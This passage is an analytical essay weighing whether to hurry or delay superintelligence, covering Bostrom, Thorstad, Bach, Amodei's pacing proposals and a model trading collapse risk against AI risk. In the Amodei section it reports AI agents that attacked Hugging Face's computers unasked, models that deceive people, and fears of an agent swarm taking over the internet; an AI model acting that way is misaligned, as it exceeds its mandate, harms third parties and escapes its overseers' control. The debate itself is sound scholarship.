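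Even on the lower figure, each second of delay in settling these stars costs more than ten trillion potential lives. That looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom draws a different conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, arriving *D* years late loses *D* billionths of it, while one extra percentage point of risk of never arriving loses a hundredth. The losses are equal when

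$$\frac{D}{10^9}=\frac{1}{100},\qquad D=10\text{ million years}$$

So a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter who enjoys it, should accept a delay of ten million years to avoid one percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom adds that the argument also works for non-utilitarians who value friendship or noble character, provided they think more of it is better and it doesn't matter when it exists.

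Bostrom's later work, as summarised by Goff (2025), lists two kinds of existential risk besides extinction and permanent stagnation. In "flawed realisation", humanity reaches advanced technology in an irredeemably bad form. In "subsequent ruination", it reaches advanced technology and then ruins its prospects. A bad transition to machine intelligence could result in extinction or flawed realisation, so Bostrom's argument gives as much reason to fear a bad transition as to fear never making one.

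### Whether a world without machine intelligence could be good

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that this approach builds one vision of the future into the study of danger. They call it "techno-utopian" and say that few people share its values. Bostrom's definition would count a peaceful world that stayed at a modest level of technology for ever as an existential catastrophe. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which kinds of society are worth having. They also worry that such huge stakes could be used to justify dangerous policies, since almost any sacrifice looks small beside 10²³ lives.

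They are right that the word "catastrophe" is partly rhetorical here. As Goff notes, what counts as a "flawed" future is subjective, yet Bostrom tells utilitarians to make minimising existential risk their overriding goal. Someone who doubts that unborn people have any claim to exist has little reason to follow him.

A world without machine intelligence could also contain many good lives. Suppose 500 million people, roughly the world's population in 1600, lived without industry for 870,000 years, Rodriguez's lower estimate of natural survival based on the genus *Homo*. With an average life of 35 years, about 12 trillion people would live, a hundred times as many as have been born so far. Yet Bostrom's lower figure implies that humanity loses about that many potential lives with each second of delay. How bad foreclosure seems therefore depends largely on whether we compare those 12 trillion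 lives with the number of people born so far or with the number who could have lived.

Even if Bostrom's numbers are rejected, the 12 trillion lives might not be good ones. In most societies before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Someone who doesn't care about distant galaxies could still consider the permanent loss of vaccines and anaesthetics a disaster. The stronger example for Cremer and Kemp's side is a rich, healthy society that decides not to build machines smarter than its members, but this isn't foreclosure because that society could later decide to build them.

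*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, applies Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe to totalitarian rule as Hannah Arendt described it, which tries to change human nature and can permanently shut people out of political life. A world government that took away the choice to build advanced AI, by banning it for ever and crushing all dissent, might therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone had enough to eat.

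### Thorstad's argument from continuing risk

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter, but thinks there may be far fewer of them than Bostrom supposes. Suppose that each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same risk *q* of extinction. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century and all the earlier ones, so the future is worth

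$$v\left[(1-q)+(1-q)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{v(1-q)}{q}$$

If *q* is one in six, Ord's estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years, the future is worth 5*v*. Removing this century's risk completely raises that to 6*v*. The gain is always *v*, the value of one century, because when the risk is higher there is more of it to remove but there are fewer future centuries to save. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, reducing the risk is therefore not overwhelmingly important. A century for eight billion people is still worth a great deal, but it is tiny compared with a future spread across a supercluster.

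The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that AI far beyond human ability, if it shared human goals, could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. It also cites a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period even if it raises the risk for a while.

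If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, removing a one-in-six risk now would be worth 167*v*. But if the dangerous period lasted ten centuries, the gain would be only 33*v*, and if it lasted twenty, about 6*v*. The reply works only if the danger falls steeply and soon. Machine intelligence might cause such a fall, which would make foreclosure a greater loss. But nobody knows whether it would, and survivors without industry would also be safe from nuclear weapons, because they couldn't build any.

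### The fear of standing still

In a 2025 talk reported in Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach said, "I'm much more afraid that we don't build AI than that we build it". He argued that something is certain to end humanity given enough time, and named climate change, supervolcanoes and our own failure to act in the interest of survival as possible causes. He sees today's freedom from predators and famine as temporary, and thinks only smarter machines can produce defences on a planetary scale before it ends.

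This is a good reason to build machine intelligence eventually, but a weaker reason to hurry. If natural disasters would kill everyone after 870,000 years on average, a two-year delay adds only about a 1 in 435,000 chance of extinction. A delay of a year or two would matter only if civilisation were likely to collapse within decades, through war or disease rather than a supervolcano.

*Why safety is not safe*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong by the user RWallace, expresses a different fear, that progress could stop without any disaster. It opens with a story set in 3009, in which a librarian travelling by horse and cart tries to find out why an earlier civilisation that flew to the Moon disappeared. He finds no trace of an apocalypse and dies without an answer. Humanity later dies out as the Sun grows hotter.

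RWallace's historical example is China, whose fleets reached East Africa in the fifteenth century and had vanished by the sixteenth. The immediate cause was political, and historians still disagree about the deeper ones. In the past, when one civilisation faltered, another carried on, but in a globalised world there may soon be no other. He thinks people notice violent dangers and overlook slow ones, although more than fifty million people die every year for lack of better technology. The present chance to leave the Earth might end at an unknown date and never return.

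One commenter answered that this was a dispute about facts. Getting the first machines smarter than people exactly right matters most if they could take over, but speed matters most if that danger is negligible and stagnation is likely. That seems correct, and the facts have changed since 2009. AI is now progressing very fast, so stagnation in the field looks unlikely. RWallace's worry still applies to a pause that is meant to be temporary but that nobody ever lifts.

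### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's 2003 paper makes an exception to "safety first" for people who care mainly about those already alive, because delay means that some of them will die of old age before better medicine arrives. His 2026 paper develops this view in detail and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If building it at once had a probability *x* of killing everyone, it would still lengthen the average life as long as

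$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

This holds for any *x* below 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33%.

But people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p* be the risk of building it today, *λ* (lambda) the rate at which that risk falls, *m*₀ the present yearly death rate, and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. The best time to wait is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{p\,(m_0+\lambda)}{m_0-m_1}$$

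If the expression after "ln" is 1 or less, the best choice is not to wait. With Bostrom's death rates, 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these results.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | None | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 80% | 5% | 18 years | 32% |

Bostrom argues that waiting is pointless if safety hardly improves, and need not take long if it improves quickly. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore advises developing machine intelligence quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

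The short waits depend on assuming a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people die each year. But Bostrom also puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 0.75% of humanity a year. The rate for today's population will rise as people age, but the present rate matters most for a short delay. Using it in the third row lengthens the best wait from three years to about eight.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes more basic objections. He says most people care about future generations and would not accept even a small risk of human extinction for a chance of living a thousand years. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In a footnote, Bostrom also allows *x* to mean the expected share of people who die. The 97% limit then has the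 odd consequence that killing 96% of humanity would be acceptable if it let the rest live for 1,400 years.

Bostrom says his models don't support any policy on their own. In an online version of the 2026 paper, he explains that he had also planned to study the timing that would minimise existential risk, but set this aside and might never do it. So the paper answers a different question from the 2003 argument and doesn't withdraw it.

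### An extra year or two

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the opposite case to Bach's in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI reliably follow human intentions.

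Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that development could become too fast for people to control. And in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

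In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants a law requiring any company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait in the meantime.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the longer wait would delay AI able to do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and that the 14-day version would delay it by about four weeks. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown.

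Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, puts the delay from the 14-day wait at 84 days, three times Lifland's figure. He allows for six more generations of models and assumes that all progress stops during each wait. He considers that delay hopelessly short and wants the companies to stop.

Politics may make even a year hard to get. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

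### What a delay costs and what it must achieve

The danger of collapse gives each of these delays a price. Suppose people could build machine intelligence now but wait *D* years. In each of those years there is a chance *c* of a collapse, and the survivors fail to recover with probability 1 − *r*. The wait therefore adds this much to the risk of foreclosure:

$$x\approx c\times D\times(1-r)$$

A two-year wait adds about 0.03 percentage points if *c* is 0.14% and *r* is 0.9, or one percentage point if *c* is 1% and *r* is 0.5. With the first pair of values, the four weeks that Lifland expects from Anthropic's experiment would add roughly one chance in 90,000.

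Now let *p* be the risk that the transition goes permanently wrong if it happens today, and *p*′ the risk after the wait. A good outcome has probability 1 − *p* without the wait and (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*′) with it. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than

$$p-p'=(1-p)\,\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The table gives the share of the AI risk that a two-year wait would have to remove.

| AI risk today | *c* = 0.14%, *r* = 0.9 | *c* = 1%, *r* = 0.9 | *c* = 1%, *r* = 0.5 |
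|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 7% | 53% | Impossible |
| 1% | 2.8% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.25% | 1.8% | 9% |
| 25% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 3% |

The top row uses the tournament superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, and 10% is Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI. At 10%, the case for waiting is strong even in the last column, where two years of work would only have to lower the risk to about 9.1%. If Amodei is right that the time could "greatly" reduce the risk, that reduction would be more than enough.

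By this calculation, hurrying makes sense for people who think AI is fairly safe and civilisation is fragile and hard to rebuild. This position is consistent but unusual. The superforecasters, who gave the low estimate of AI risk, also think other catastrophes are unlikely, so they belong in the first column. Hurrying also makes sense for anyone who thinks waiting would achieve nothing.

By the same reasoning, people who care about humanity's long-term future should wait until the yearly fall in AI risk is no bigger than the yearly risk of foreclosure. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, that takes about 26 years with the figures in the first column and about 10 with those in the last. Bostrom's calculation for people alive today gave three years, or about eight with the actual death rate. The longer waits are probably overestimates, since safety research would run into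 harder problems well before then. But a two-year wait is shorter than all of these.

#### What the sum leaves out

The largest omission is the people who would die during the wait. At 170,000 a day, about 124 million people die in two years, or 1.5% of humanity. If machine intelligence could have saved all of them at once, a two-year wait would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. That is more than the loss from added foreclosure risk under any of the assumptions in the table. New medicines would take years to reach everyone, so the required reduction is smaller.

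The sum also treats *c* as fixed, although AI weaker than humans could raise it during the wait, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen. An increase from 0.14% to 1% would multiply the expected loss from waiting by about seven. A slowdown might also reduce *c*, if it eased the rivalry between America and China or delayed such systems.

An official pause does not always delay AI by the pause's full length, or make it any safer. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, leading to explosive AI progress when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, causing much of the loss that hurrying is supposed to prevent.

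Finally, the people who decide may not consider humanity's long-term future. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. If a company launches as soon as it considers the danger tolerable, better safety techniques may bring the launch forward.
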